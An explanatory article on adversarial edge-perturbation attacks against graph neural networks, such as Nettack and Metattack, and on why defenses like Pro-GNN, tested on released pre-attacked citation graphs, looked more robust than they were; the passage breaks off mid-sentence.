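# Testing graph neural network defenses on fixed, pre-attacked graphs, and why the results misled

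## How graph neural networks are attacked and how defenses are tested

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node in a graph using the node's own features and those of its neighbors. The nodes might be bank customers, social media accounts or scientific papers, and the edges payments, friendships or citations. Using the neighbors' features makes these networks more accurate, but it also gives an outsider a way to interfere. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of a fraudster who invents links to customers with good credit to evade a detection model.

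Researchers published the first attacks of this kind on GNNs in 2018, and defenses soon followed. From about 2019, many papers that proposed a defense tested it on graphs already altered to attack a different, undefended model. Those tests made the defenses look stronger than they were.

### Classifying papers in a citation graph

Most of this research uses node classification on a few small citation graphs, of which Cora is the best known. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which became the standard model. Its version of Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics, and each paper has 1,433 features that record which words occur in it. The network learns from the topics of 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and has to predict the topics of others. During training it sees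 the words and links of every paper, including the test papers, but not the test papers' topics.

(The names are slippery. Cora-ML, with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, is a different graph, and some attack papers write plain "Cora" when they mean it.)

The links go into an adjacency matrix, a square table $A$ with one row and one column per paper. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if papers $i$ and $j$ share a citation link and 0 if they do not. Links have no direction in this setting, so each one fills two mirror-image cells. A two-layer GCN then computes

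$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\;W^{(1)}\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

In the formula, $X$ is the table of word features, with one row per paper. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every paper to itself, so that its own words count too. $\tilde D$ holds the degree $d_i$ of each paper $i$, which is its number of links, including the one to itself. Multiplying by $\hat A$ replaces each paper's row with a weighted sum of its neighbors' rows, where neighbor $j$ of paper $i$ has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. People usually call this averaging, although the weights need not add up to one. The matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ hold the numbers the network learns, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and softmax turns the final scores into a probability for each topic. Because the averaging happens twice, a prediction depends on papers up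 to two links away.

Kipf and Welling's GCN used the links between papers to classify 81.5% of the test papers correctly, against 55.1% for a comparable network that ignored the graph. An attacker can hope to erase this gain of about 26 points by tampering with the links.

### What one added edge can do

Suppose the network has finished learning and each paper carries a score, positive for the topic "theory" and negative for "neural networks". The target paper scores +1 and has links to two theory papers that also score +1. All three have degree 3, counting self-links, so each gets the weight 1/3. An attacker now adds a link to a paper that scores −4 and had one link before. One round of averaging gives:

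| Input | Score | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself | +1 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| First neighbor | +1 | 0.333 | 0.289 |
| Second neighbor | +1 | 0.333 | 0.289 |
| Added paper | −4 | none | −1.155 |
| Sum | | 1.000 | −0.327 |

The predicted topic flips, even though three of the four inputs still point to theory. A mean puts no cap on what one input can contribute. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, express this through the breakdown point, a notion from robust statistics: the smallest share of bad inputs that can drag the result arbitrarily far. For the GCN's weighted mean over $n$ inputs it is $1/(n+1)$, the lowest value possible, since a single bad input suffices. For a median it is one half. (The median of the four scores above is still +1.)

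The effect is common on real graphs. Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on Cora, kept it fixed, and for every node tried adding or deleting each possible link to that node, one at a time. For 79.57% of the nodes, at least one insertion changed the node's predicted class, while a deletion did so for only 14.26%. The search covered roughly 2,500 possible partners per node and attacked each node separately, so the results do not mean that one edge can flip 80% of a graph at once.

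### The attacker's problem

A perturbation is the set of edges an attacker adds or removes, and the budget, $\Delta$, is the largest number of edge changes allowed. A global attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set, and its budget is usually a share of all the edges in the graph. A local attack targets one node, and its budget usually depends on that node's degree. For example, if the node has ten neighbors and the budget is 70% of its degree, the attacker may change seven edges.

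Timing matters as well. In an evasion attack the graph changes after the model has finished training. In a poisoning attack it changes before, and the model then learns from the altered graph. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write the poisoning problem as

$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A,X),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde A,X),\,y\big).$$

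Here $f_\theta$ is the model with learned parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the correct classes, and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ measures how wrong the predictions are, over all test nodes or for the one target. The set $\Phi(A)$ contains every graph $\tilde A$ within the budget, meaning it differs from $A$ in at most $2\Delta$ cells, two for each changed edge. For evasion, only the right-hand part changes. The model trains on the clean $A$ instead of $\tilde A$, so $\theta^*$ is a constant.

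Poisoning is much harder to compute than evasion, because each candidate graph requires training the model again. It is also the more natural setting for a citation graph, where the test papers and their links are already present during training. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) calls evasion unrealistic for such graphs.

Nobody solves either problem exactly at realistic budgets. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of papers, and a budget of 5% of its edges allows 399 changes, so there are far too many possible perturbations to check them all. The worst-case accuracy, the lowest that any perturbation within the budget can cause, is therefore unknown in practice. Papers instead report robust accuracy, the accuracy a model keeps under a particular attack, which can be well above the worst case.

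### Nettack: one target, one edge at a time

Zügner and colleagues presented Nettack, a local attack that avoids the retraining problem by using a surrogate, a model the attacker optimizes against in place of the one finally tested. Their surrogate is a linearized GCN. Removing the ReLU lets the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$, which reduces the model to $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) describes the same kind of model as a fixed smoothing of the features over the graph, followed by ordinary logistic regression.

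The attack on a target $v$ whose current class is $c_{\text{old}}$ runs as follows.

1. Train the surrogate once on the clean graph and freeze $W$.
2. Take the surrogate's score for the best wrong class minus its score for the current one, $\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}[\hat A^2XW]_{v,c}-[\hat A^2XW]_{v,c_{\text{old}}}$. A positive value means the surrogate has changed its prediction.
3. For each edge change the rules permit, compute the exact value this difference would have afterwards.
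4. Make the change with the highest value, and return to step 3 with the new graph until the budget runs out.

This greedy search takes the best single step each time and never goes back. The exact scoring in step 3 is important because the gradient, which attacks on image classifiers usually follow, describes the effect of a very small change, and an edge can only be present or absent. When Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the true change in the loss, the two often disagreed, sometimes even in sign. Exact scoring still takes little computation because the surrogate's prediction for $v$ involves only papers within two links of it, and the researchers derived a formula that updates each relevant entry of $\hat A^2$ in constant time.

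For stealth, Nettack allows a change only if a statistical test finds little difference between the degree distributions of the old and new graphs. Within that limit, the attacker can edit the target's own links (a direct attack) or only those of other nodes (an influencer attack). The original version can alter word features too.

The attack was allowed as many changes as the target's degree plus two. In the reported results, the share of targets classified correctly by a GCN retrained on the altered Cora-ML graph fell from 0.90 to 0.01. Adding random links to papers of other classes lowered the share to 0.61, and influencer attacks lowered it to 0.67. Nodes with more than a hundred links fared little better than the rest, though the attack was allowed more changes on them.

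*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme result with a much smaller budget. The study used a carefully tuned GCN and 50 targets per run, including ten of the highest-degree nodes. One edge from Nettack flipped 29.6% of the Cora targets in evasion and 33.5% in poisoning. Chen and colleagues' exhaustive search, also with one edge, reached almost 80%. Their search tried every edge on the model under attack, whereas Nettack chose its edge using a surrogate. The gap cannot be attributed entirely to the surrogate, because the two experiments also differ in their targets and in how they trained the GCN.

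### Metattack: gradients through training

Nettack holds $W$ fixed, so its search does not account for how the model will change when it trains on the altered graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a global poisoning attack that addresses this retraining directly.

The idea is to treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, one of the settings an engineer would normally fix before training, and to ask how the outcome of training depends on it. Gradient descent is a chain of steps,

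$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A,X)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $A$ enters at every step. An attacker can therefore differentiate the final loss with respect to each cell of $A$, back through the whole chain to the starting weights. Zügner and Günnemann unrolled 100 steps this way. The result, the meta-gradient, estimates how much a small change in each cell would hurt the model after it has trained on the changed graph. For every pair of nodes it yields a score,

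$$S(u,v)=\nabla^{\text{meta}}_{A_{uv}}\cdot(1-2A_{uv}),$$

in which the second factor flips the sign for edges that already exist, since the only thing to do with those is remove them. The attacker makes the permitted change with the highest score, resets the surrogate to random weights, trains it again and repeats. For a 5% budget on Cora-ML that comes to 399 rounds of training. The surrogate is the same linearized GCN, and the limit on the degree distribution carries over from Nettack.

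The attacker does not know the test papers' topics and so cannot measure the error on them. In the strongest variant at that budget, the surrogate first predicts those topics from the clean graph, and the attack then maximizes the error relative to those predictions.

On Cora-ML, changing 5% of the edges this way raised the GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5%, and changing 10% raised it to 34.5%. A baseline that knew every paper's true topic, and randomly cut links within topics and added links between them, raised the error to only 18.0% at the 5% budget. So Metattack does more than mix topics, although most of its changes did that. About 80% of its changes added links, and 71% of all changes added links between papers on different topics.

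Most of the harm comes through the weights a model learns from the corrupted graph. In one experiment, Zügner and Günnemann altered a quarter of the edges. A GCN trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the corrupted one. When trained on the corrupted graph, it was only about 50% accurate on the clean one. The same perturbation can therefore do severe damage as poisoning, before training, and almost none as evasion, after training. A robustness figure means little unless the paper specifies which type of attack was tested.

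### Defenses, and the model the attacker optimizes against

Defenses fall into a few families. Some clean the graph. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) proposes deleting suspect edges before training, such as links between papers with few words in common. Pro-GNN, the system Jin, Ma and colleagues present in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), learns a corrected graph together with the classifier. Other defenses change the training, for example by showing the network perturbed inputs. Still others change the aggregation, either by replacing the weighted mean with a more robust statistic, as in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020), or by giving dubious neighbors less weight.

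To test a defense against poisoning, researchers usually run an attack such as Metattack on a standard graph, train the defended model and an undefended GCN on the result, and compare the two accuracies. They can also skip the attack and download the pre-attacked graphs from the Pro-GNN paper.

What such a comparison is worth depends on which model the attacker optimized against. Write $f$ for the defended model and $g$ for a surrogate, and leave the training condition aside:

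$$\tilde A_{\text{transfer}}=\arg\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(g(\tilde A,X),y\big),\qquad \tilde A_{\text{adaptive}}=\arg\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f(\tilde A,X),y\big).$$

The test measures the accuracy of $f$ in both cases. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on $g$ and then applies it to $f$. If $g$ has none of the defense's protective measures, the attack is also non-adaptive, meaning that it ignores the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defense works and computes the perturbation on $f$ itself. For example, against the defense that deletes links between papers with few words in common, a transfer attacker may use most of the budget on links that the defense will delete. An adaptive attacker considers only links that the defense will keep, and looks for the most harmful of these.

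Whether an attack is adaptive depends on how the attacker uses the algorithm. An attacker could make Metattack adaptive by taking gradients through the training of a defended model instead of the linearized GCN. As published, though, both Nettack and Metattack work on the linearized GCN, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that these two attacks were the most common sources of the perturbations in defense papers. Researchers still use this surrogate model. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) derives a new attack on node features from it and uses Nettack as one point of comparison.

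Strictly speaking, an undefended GCN trained on a Metattack graph also faces a transfer attack, because the attacker used a surrogate model instead of that GCN. But the surrogate is the same two-layer network without its ReLU, so it is much more similar to the GCN than to a model that deletes edges or takes medians.

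## The released perturbed graphs and the results reported on them

Since 2020, researchers have been able to test a new defense against a transfer attack without computing the attack themselves. The Michigan State University group that developed Pro-GNN put a set of perturbed graphs online with its code, and the group's software library, DeepRobust, can download them. In *DeepRobust*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe the library as a collection of attacks and defenses for images and graphs, and they list both clean and pre-attacked graphs among its contents.

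### What the files contain

DeepRobust loads the graphs through the Python class PrePtbDataset. According to the library's documentation page *Graph Dataset*, the files cover the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and Polblogs, a network of political blogs. Each of the four has five Metattack graphs, with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25% of the edges changed, and five Nettack graphs, with one to five changes per target node, for a total of 40 perturbed graphs.

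The number of edge changes behind a Metattack percentage varies a lot between the graphs:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Changes at 5% | Changes at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 253 | 1,267 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 183 | 917 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 | 835 | 4,178 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 2,216 | 11,084 |

(Cora is smaller here than in Kipf and Welling's version because the files keep only the largest connected component, the biggest group of papers that citation links join together.)

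The perturbations come from the original TensorFlow code for Metattack and Nettack. An older DeepRobust class with a confusingly similar name, PtbDataset, loads only graphs that the library's own version of Metattack perturbed at the 5% rate.

Each file holds a perturbed adjacency matrix, and the Nettack files also list the target nodes. The word features, correct classes and split come from the clean dataset. The split assigns 10% of the nodes to training, 10% to validation and 80% to testing. Researchers use the validation nodes to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. All the perturbations of a given graph share one split, which was drawn at random with seed 15.

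The split must match the perturbation because Metattack differentiates through training on particular labeled nodes. If a user trains on different nodes, the attack was optimized for a different training run from the one being tested. The documentation therefore instructs users to request the Pro-GNN split or set the seed to 15. The usage example in DeepRobust's API reference omits this step. It loads clean Cora without a seed, which produces a new random split, and then loads the attacked matrix. According to the library's source code, the ready-made Pro-GNN split does not cover Polblogs, so users of that graph have to set the seed themselves.

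According to the README file of the Pro-GNN code, reproduced in GitPedia's *Pro GNN* (2020), a GCN's accuracy on Pubmed comes out around 85% if a few particular lines of code are left out, because the split then differs from the paper's. The README gives no perturbation rate for this figure. But the paper reports GCN accuracies from 83.1% down to 75.5% on the five attacked Pubmed graphs, so if the 85% was measured on one of them, the wrong split undid part of the attack's effect.

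### A typical evaluation

The usual test takes about twenty lines of code. DeepRobust's *Introduction to Graph Defense with Examples* goes through it for Cora:

1. Load the clean graph with the Pro-GNN split.
2. Load a perturbed adjacency matrix, for example Metattack at 5%.
3. Train an undefended GCN on the clean graph and measure its test accuracy. Then train it on the perturbed graph and measure again.
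4. Train a defended model on the same perturbed graph. The example uses GCN-Jaccard, the defense that deletes links between papers with few words in common. Its measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two papers share divided by the number that occur in either, and the example sets the threshold at 0.03.
5. Measure the defended model's accuracy on the test nodes. For a Nettack graph, use only the listed targets.

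The defense passes if it scores well above the GCN from step 3. In their 2020 review of the field, Jin and colleagues describe the last step as letting the perturbed graph and the defense model "compete against each other". But only the defense can adapt to its opponent, because the matrix in step 2 is the same whatever model is used in step 4.

Metattack retrains its surrogate after every edge change, so producing the 25% graph for Cora takes 1,267 rounds of training. The shared files save other researchers this computation and let readers compare results from different papers without worrying about whose attack was better. Researchers could also generate new Metattack graphs with a script in the Pro-GNN code, and in a later README note the Pro-GNN group encourages them to attack larger graphs with more scalable methods.

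### Pro-GNN's diagnosis and design

In the Pro-GNN paper, Jin and colleagues started from the changes Metattack makes to a graph. They found that the attack raises the rank of the adjacency matrix, increases its singular values, and links nodes with very different features.

The rank of a graph's adjacency matrix is the number of rows that remain after discarding every row that is a combination of others. Singular values measure the strength of each independent pattern in the matrix. Nodes in a tight community link to much the same neighbors, so their rows are similar and the rank stays low. A link to a distant community adds an entry that does not fit the pattern. As a check, the researchers removed edges from an attacked graph, and the rank fell faster when they removed the attacker's edges than when they removed ordinary ones.

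Pro-GNN tries to reverse this damage. It treats the clean graph as an unknown matrix $S$, which it learns together with the parameters $\theta$ of a GCN:

$$\min_{S,\theta}\ \|\tilde A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)+\gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S,X),y\big).$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the attacked matrix that the defender receives. The first term keeps $S$ close to it, on the assumption that the attacker changed only a small part. The second adds up the entries of $S$ and so favors a graph with few edges. The third, the nuclear norm, adds up the singular values and pushes the rank down. The fourth is a penalty on links between unlike nodes. Written out, it is

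$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)=\frac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\Big\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the feature row of node $i$ and $d_i$ its degree in the learned graph. The last term is the ordinary training loss, with $y$ the known classes, and $\alpha,\beta,\lambda,\gamma$ set how much each part counts. The entries of $S$ may take any value between 0 and 1, so Pro-GNN can fade an edge without deleting it.

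Training starts from $S=\tilde A$ and alternates between updating $S$ and training the GCN. To update $S$, the algorithm takes a gradient step on the smooth parts of the objective, then subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value, stopping at zero, which removes the weakest patterns. It shrinks the individual entries in the same way, makes the matrix symmetric again and clips its entries to the allowed range. It then trains the GCN for a few steps on the current $S$ and repeats the cycle.

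### The reported accuracy

Jin and colleagues compared Pro-GNN with an undefended GCN and several earlier defenses, including GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD and RGCN. GCN-SVD replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation before training. RGCN represents each node as a Gaussian distribution instead of a single point and gives less weight to nodes with high variance. The figures below are test accuracies in percent under Metattack, averaged over ten runs.

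| Graph and rate | GCN | RGCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, clean | 83.5 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| Cora, 5% | 76.6 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Cora, 10% | 70.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 71.5 | 79.0 |
| Cora, 15% | 65.1 | 66.8 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 76.4 |
| Cora, 20% | 59.6 | 59.3 | 65.7 | 58.9 | 73.3 |
| Cora, 25% | 47.5 | 50.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 69.7 |
| Citeseer, clean | 72.0 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
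| Citeseer, 25% | 56.9 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 57.2 | 69.0 |
| Polblogs, clean | 95.7 | 95.2 | – | 95.3 | 93.2 |
| Polblogs, 5% | 73.1 | 74.3 | – | 89.1 | 93.3 |
| Polblogs, 25% | 49.2 | 56.0 | – | 48.7 | 63.2 |
| Pubmed, clean | 87.2 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 87.3 |
| Pubmed, 25% | 75.5 | 68.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 86.8 |

Polblogs has no node features, so GCN-Jaccard does not apply there, and Pro-GNN runs without its feature term. For Pubmed, the researchers used an approximate version of Metattack to save memory and time, which may partly explain why the GCN loses less accuracy there.

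These results are impressive. On Cora with a quarter of the edges changed, Pro-GNN's accuracy is 22 points higher than the GCN's and nearly 9 points higher than that of the next-best defense in the table. On Pubmed, its accuracy drops by only about half a point between the clean graph and the worst attacked one.

A second comparison in the same paper makes these results look less dramatic. Jin and colleagues also trained a GCN without the graph, so that it classified each node from its features alone. At the 25% rate, this network scored 62.1% on Cora, 63.8% on Citeseer and 84.1% on Pubmed. RGCN, GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD all scored lower on all three graphs, so discarding the links would have worked better than using any of these defenses. Pro-GNN did beat the graph-free network, by 7.6 points on Cora, 5.2 on Citeseer and 2.7 on Pubmed. But ignoring the graph was enough to gain almost 15 of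 the 22 points by which Pro-GNN beat the GCN on Cora.

Another baseline, the graph attention network GAT, learns how much weight to give each neighbor. It was not designed as a defense, but on Cora it scored 80.4% at the 5% rate and 75.6% at 10%, ahead of GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD and RGCN both times. *GARNET* (2022), which proposes another method for cleaning graphs, reports a similar result for GPRGNN, a network that borrows from the PageRank algorithm. After a 20% Metattack on Cora, GPRGNN scored 74.3% with no protection, while a GCN with Pro-GNN's protection scored 72.3%. So changing the architecture alone could help as much as adding a defense, at least against perturbations that the attacker had optimized on a linearized GCN.

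Jin and colleagues also tested which parts of Pro-GNN mattered. Removing the feature term cut accuracy on Cora from 69.7% to 56.5% at a 25% perturbation rate, but raised it slightly at 5%. The nuclear norm helped more than any other term used alone. A two-stage version, which cleans the graph before training a GCN on it, did well at high perturbation rates but reached only 73.7% on Cora at 5%, below the GCN with no defense. In the graphs that Pro-GNN learned from attacked Pubmed and Polblogs, the attacker's edges had much smaller weights than the ordinary ones.

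### One attack for both design and test

All of this is good evidence that Pro-GNN removes the traces of Metattack. But Pro-GNN's designers chose which traces to remove by studying Metattack. They measured how the attack changes rank, singular values and feature differences, wrote a penalty for each, and then ran their main test on graphs that Metattack had perturbed. A defense built this way should do well on such a test, and a high score is little evidence of how it would handle a perturbation that leaves different traces.

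The choice of traces had support in earlier findings that Nettack mainly disturbs the high-rank part of the matrix and that attackers tend to link dissimilar nodes. But those findings were also based on attackers who had no reason to hide either tendency. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that in a number of defense papers, the designers look for a property that separates clean edges from adversarial ones, often by studying a single attack such as Nettack, and then filter on that property.

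Pro-GNN's other two tests add some evidence. In the Nettack test, Jin and colleagues made one to five changes per target and measured accuracy on the targets only. Pro-GNN did best in most cases, and with five changes on Citeseer it beat the GCN by 23 points and the other defenses by 11. In the random test, they added fake edges at rates from 20% to 100%, and Pro-GNN came first at every rate. Pro-GNN therefore does more than undo one algorithm's choices, and its ability to cope with ordinary noise is useful in itself.

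Neither the Nettack test nor the random-edge test involves an attacker who tries to get past Pro-GNN. Nettack, like Metattack, chooses its edges using a linearized GCN. In a graph with seven topics, most pairs of papers are on different topics, so random edges mostly create the kind of link that Pro-GNN's feature term penalizes. Jin and colleagues concluded from the three tests that Pro-GNN can "defend various types of adversarial attacks", which they called desirable because real attackers may use any method, but the three types of attack have too much in common to support that conclusion.

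*GARNET* includes a test with an attack that leaves different traces. LowBlow comes from the inventors of GCN-SVD and targets the low-rank part of the matrix, which low-rank defenses preserve. The researchers used GPRGNN as the base model and a 20% rate on Cora:

| Protection | Metattack | LowBlow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Low-rank approximation | 78.5 | 26.0 |
| Pro-GNN | 76.3 | 69.9 |
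| GARNET | 81.3 | 77.7 |

Under Metattack, Pro-GNN adds two points to the unprotected model, and under LowBlow it costs five. The plain low-rank approximation collapses. LowBlow does break a rule that Metattack respects, since it need not preserve the degree distribution, so the two columns do not describe equally stealthy attackers. Still, the ranking of the defenses depends on which attack the researchers chose. (GARNET's own lead deserves the same suspicion. LowBlow was not computed against it, and the paper explains that one of its steps has no usable gradient, which made a custom attack difficult.)

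Some later researchers picked Metattack because the traces it leaves suited their method. *Robust Graph Structure Learning with the Alignment of Features and Adjacency Matrix* (2023) proposes using node features to recover the original graph. It justifies using Metattack in its experiments by citing the Pro-GNN finding that the attack connects nodes with very different features. This choice makes sense for showing that the method works as intended, but it is close to circular as a test of robustness, because the attack was chosen for the traces the defense relies on.

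### Later papers on the same graphs and settings

Later papers adopted the Pro-GNN setup. It is not always clear whether they used the released files or only the same settings, but the published tables sometimes show which.

*Elastic Graph Neural Networks* (2021) introduces a model that tolerates large differences between some neighbors while smoothing out the rest, so that a few bad links do less harm. The experiments use Metattack on the same four graphs, with the same 10/10/80 split, at rates up to 20%. The paper describes the attacked graphs as newly generated with DeepRobust, but its accuracies for the undefended GCN and GAT match the Pro-GNN table, after rounding, in 39 of 40 cells. Averages over ten new training runs on new perturbations would be unlikely to match another paper's this closely, so the baseline columns were very probably copied, and the graphs may well be the released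 ones too. If the new model did run on different graphs, its reported lead over the GCN, 12.1 points on Cora at 15%, comes from comparing accuracies under two different perturbations.

The practice continued the following year. *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) extended Pro-GNN's objective with terms that pull the learned graph toward the pattern of two- and three-step paths, on the theory that an attacker can disturb single links more easily than whole sets of paths. Its columns for GCN, GAT, RGCN and GCN-Jaccard again match the 2020 table. The Pro-GNN column also matches, showing at each perturbation rate the better result of the full version and the one without the feature term. The elastic model's column ends at 20%, as the results in that model's own paper did, and its 25% entry is blank.

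Copying numbers is legitimate if everyone uses the same files, and easy comparison is one of the reasons for having them, but several tables of results can then rest on one set of training runs from 2020. The gains over those numbers were often small. On Cora, Yang and colleagues reported 79.3 ± 1.3 against Pro-GNN's 79.0 ± 0.6 at a 10% perturbation rate, and 71.5 ± 1.5 against 69.7 ± 1.7 at 25%. The gap was wide only on Polblogs, at 83.0% against 63.2% for the highest rate.

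*Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks through p-Laplacian* (2024) follows the Pro-GNN setup for both attacks, down to the choice of Nettack targets. A year later, Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *β-GNN*, obtained their Nettack graphs from earlier papers, Pro-GNN among them. Their defense mixes the output of a GNN with that of a plain network that sees only the features:

$$\hat y=\beta\,\hat y_{\text{GNN}}+(1-\beta)\,\hat y_{\text{features}},$$

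and it learns the weight $\beta$ during training. If an attack makes the links unreliable, $\beta$ should fall. With five changes per target on Cora, the mixture raised a GCN's accuracy from 52.8% to 64.0%, and the feature-only network scored 60.2%. On Pubmed the mixture raised the GCN from 68.9% to 83.1%, but there the feature-only network reached 85.8% by itself. As with the 2020 table, a large improvement over an attacked GCN can leave a model behind one that never looks at the graph.

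These examples all name their attacks, and some name the source of the graphs, but many papers were vaguer. Mujkanovic and colleagues categorized 49 defenses for their 2022 study and found transfer attacks so routine that authors often did not mention using one. Some wrote only that they had applied PGD (projected gradient descent), which searches for a perturbation by following gradients, and did not say which model they had attacked. Mujkanovic and colleagues concluded that these authors had almost certainly run PGD on an undefended GCN and transferred the result. For some papers, they also had to infer whether the attack came before or after training.

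Two papers attacked their own defenses. The GCN-SVD paper includes such an attack, but it changes entries throughout the adjacency matrix by fractional amounts instead of adding and removing whole edges. The Soft-Median-GDC paper applies gradient-based attacks directly to its defense, which aggregates neighbors with a softened median. In most of the other papers, readers could not tell from a table of "accuracy under attack" which model the attack had targeted.

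### What a fixed file hides

Even as a test of robustness to transferred Metattack perturbations, a single file per rate has its limits. One is that the error bars leave out most of what could vary. Let $a$ be a model's test accuracy and $s$ a split together with the perturbation computed for it. The variance of $a$ then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a)=\mathbb E_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb E[a\mid s]\big).$$

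Accuracy $a$ varies between training runs on the same attacked graph, mainly because of the random starting weights, and it also varies from one split and perturbation $s$ to another. Ten runs on a released file estimate $\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s)$ for a single $s$, so they give no information about the variation across splits and perturbations. Pro-GNN's table gives its Pubmed accuracy at 25% perturbation as 86.76 ± 0.19. The small range shows only that repeated training on that graph gives nearly the same accuracy, and another attacked version of Pubmed could give a different one.

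The problem is worse for close comparisons. If two defenses differ by a third of a point on one perturbed Cora graph, a second perturbed graph could easily reverse their order, and more runs on the first can't show whether it would. The perturbation was made for the split generated with seed 15, so each new split requires running the attack again. Mujkanovic and colleagues used five splits in their experiments.

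Jin and colleagues chose settings by the loss and accuracy on validation nodes, which are part of the graph being tested. They considered six values for GCN-Jaccard's similarity threshold and six for GCN-SVD's rank, and kept the default settings for GCN and GAT. According to GitPedia's copy of the README, Pro-GNN used the same settings at every perturbation rate for a given graph. The choice of settings still mattered. In a sensitivity test on Cora at the 10% rate, a good weight for the nuclear norm raised accuracy by more than ten points compared with leaving the term out.

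Tuning on a poisoned graph's validation labels can be defended, because anyone who receives the graph also receives those labels. It is harder to defend when many papers use the same few graphs. Each group tries out designs and settings and publishes what scores well, and the next group starts from there. After several years, the 40 files have in effect become development data, and part of the reported progress may come from fitting their particular edges. Nobody can measure how large that part is from the files alone.

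Later papers handled tuning in different ways. *GARNET* tuned the competing defenses against a small perturbation and kept those settings for larger ones. For the elastic model, the researchers fixed most settings and searched over four values for each of two coefficients. Aslan and colleagues tuned each basic network on clean graphs so that it would not adapt to the attack, but gave the competing defenses settings from earlier work. Robust accuracies in similar-looking tables may therefore not be directly comparable.

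The Nettack files are also limited in their choice of targets. They include only test nodes with a degree above 10, and the attacker can make at most five changes for each. For a target with 11 links, the smallest degree that qualifies, five changes equal 45% of the degree, and the share is lower for better-connected targets. Nodes with a degree above 10 are also unusual in this version of Cora, where the average degree is about four.

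The budget in the original Nettack paper allowed up to 13 changes for a node with 11 links, and the GCN classified only 1% of the Cora-ML targets correctly. With five changes on Cora, Aslan and colleagues' undefended GCN still classified 52.8% correctly. The graphs and the selection of targets differ, so the smaller budget can't explain the whole gap, but the attacks in the released files are clearly much weaker than what Nettack can do to an undefended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead picked targets with degrees from 1 to 25 and set the budget as a share of each target's degree, up to 200%.

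## Why accuracy under a transferred attack overstates robustness

A defense that scores 80% on a released Metattack graph has been tested against only one perturbation, while a claim of robustness covers every perturbation within the budget. The score is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and even weaker when the attacker designed the perturbation to hurt a different model.

### One perturbation gives only an upper bound

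Write $\mathrm{acc}_f(\tilde A)$ for the test accuracy of model $f$ on the perturbed graph $\tilde A$. The argument is the same for poisoning and evasion. The worst-case accuracy $R_f$ is the smallest value this can take within the budget, so no single attack can produce a lower one:

$$R_f=\min_{A'\in\Phi(A)}\mathrm{acc}_f(A')\ \le\ \mathrm{acc}_f(\tilde A)\qquad\text{for every }\tilde A\in\Phi(A).$$

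Every attack therefore yields a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy, however feeble the attack is. Even leaving the graph alone yields one, namely the clean accuracy. What matters is how far the bound lies above $R_f$. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, studied this distance for image classifiers and called it a model's "obscurity" to an attacker. They defined it in terms of loss. In terms of accuracy it is the slack in the bound:

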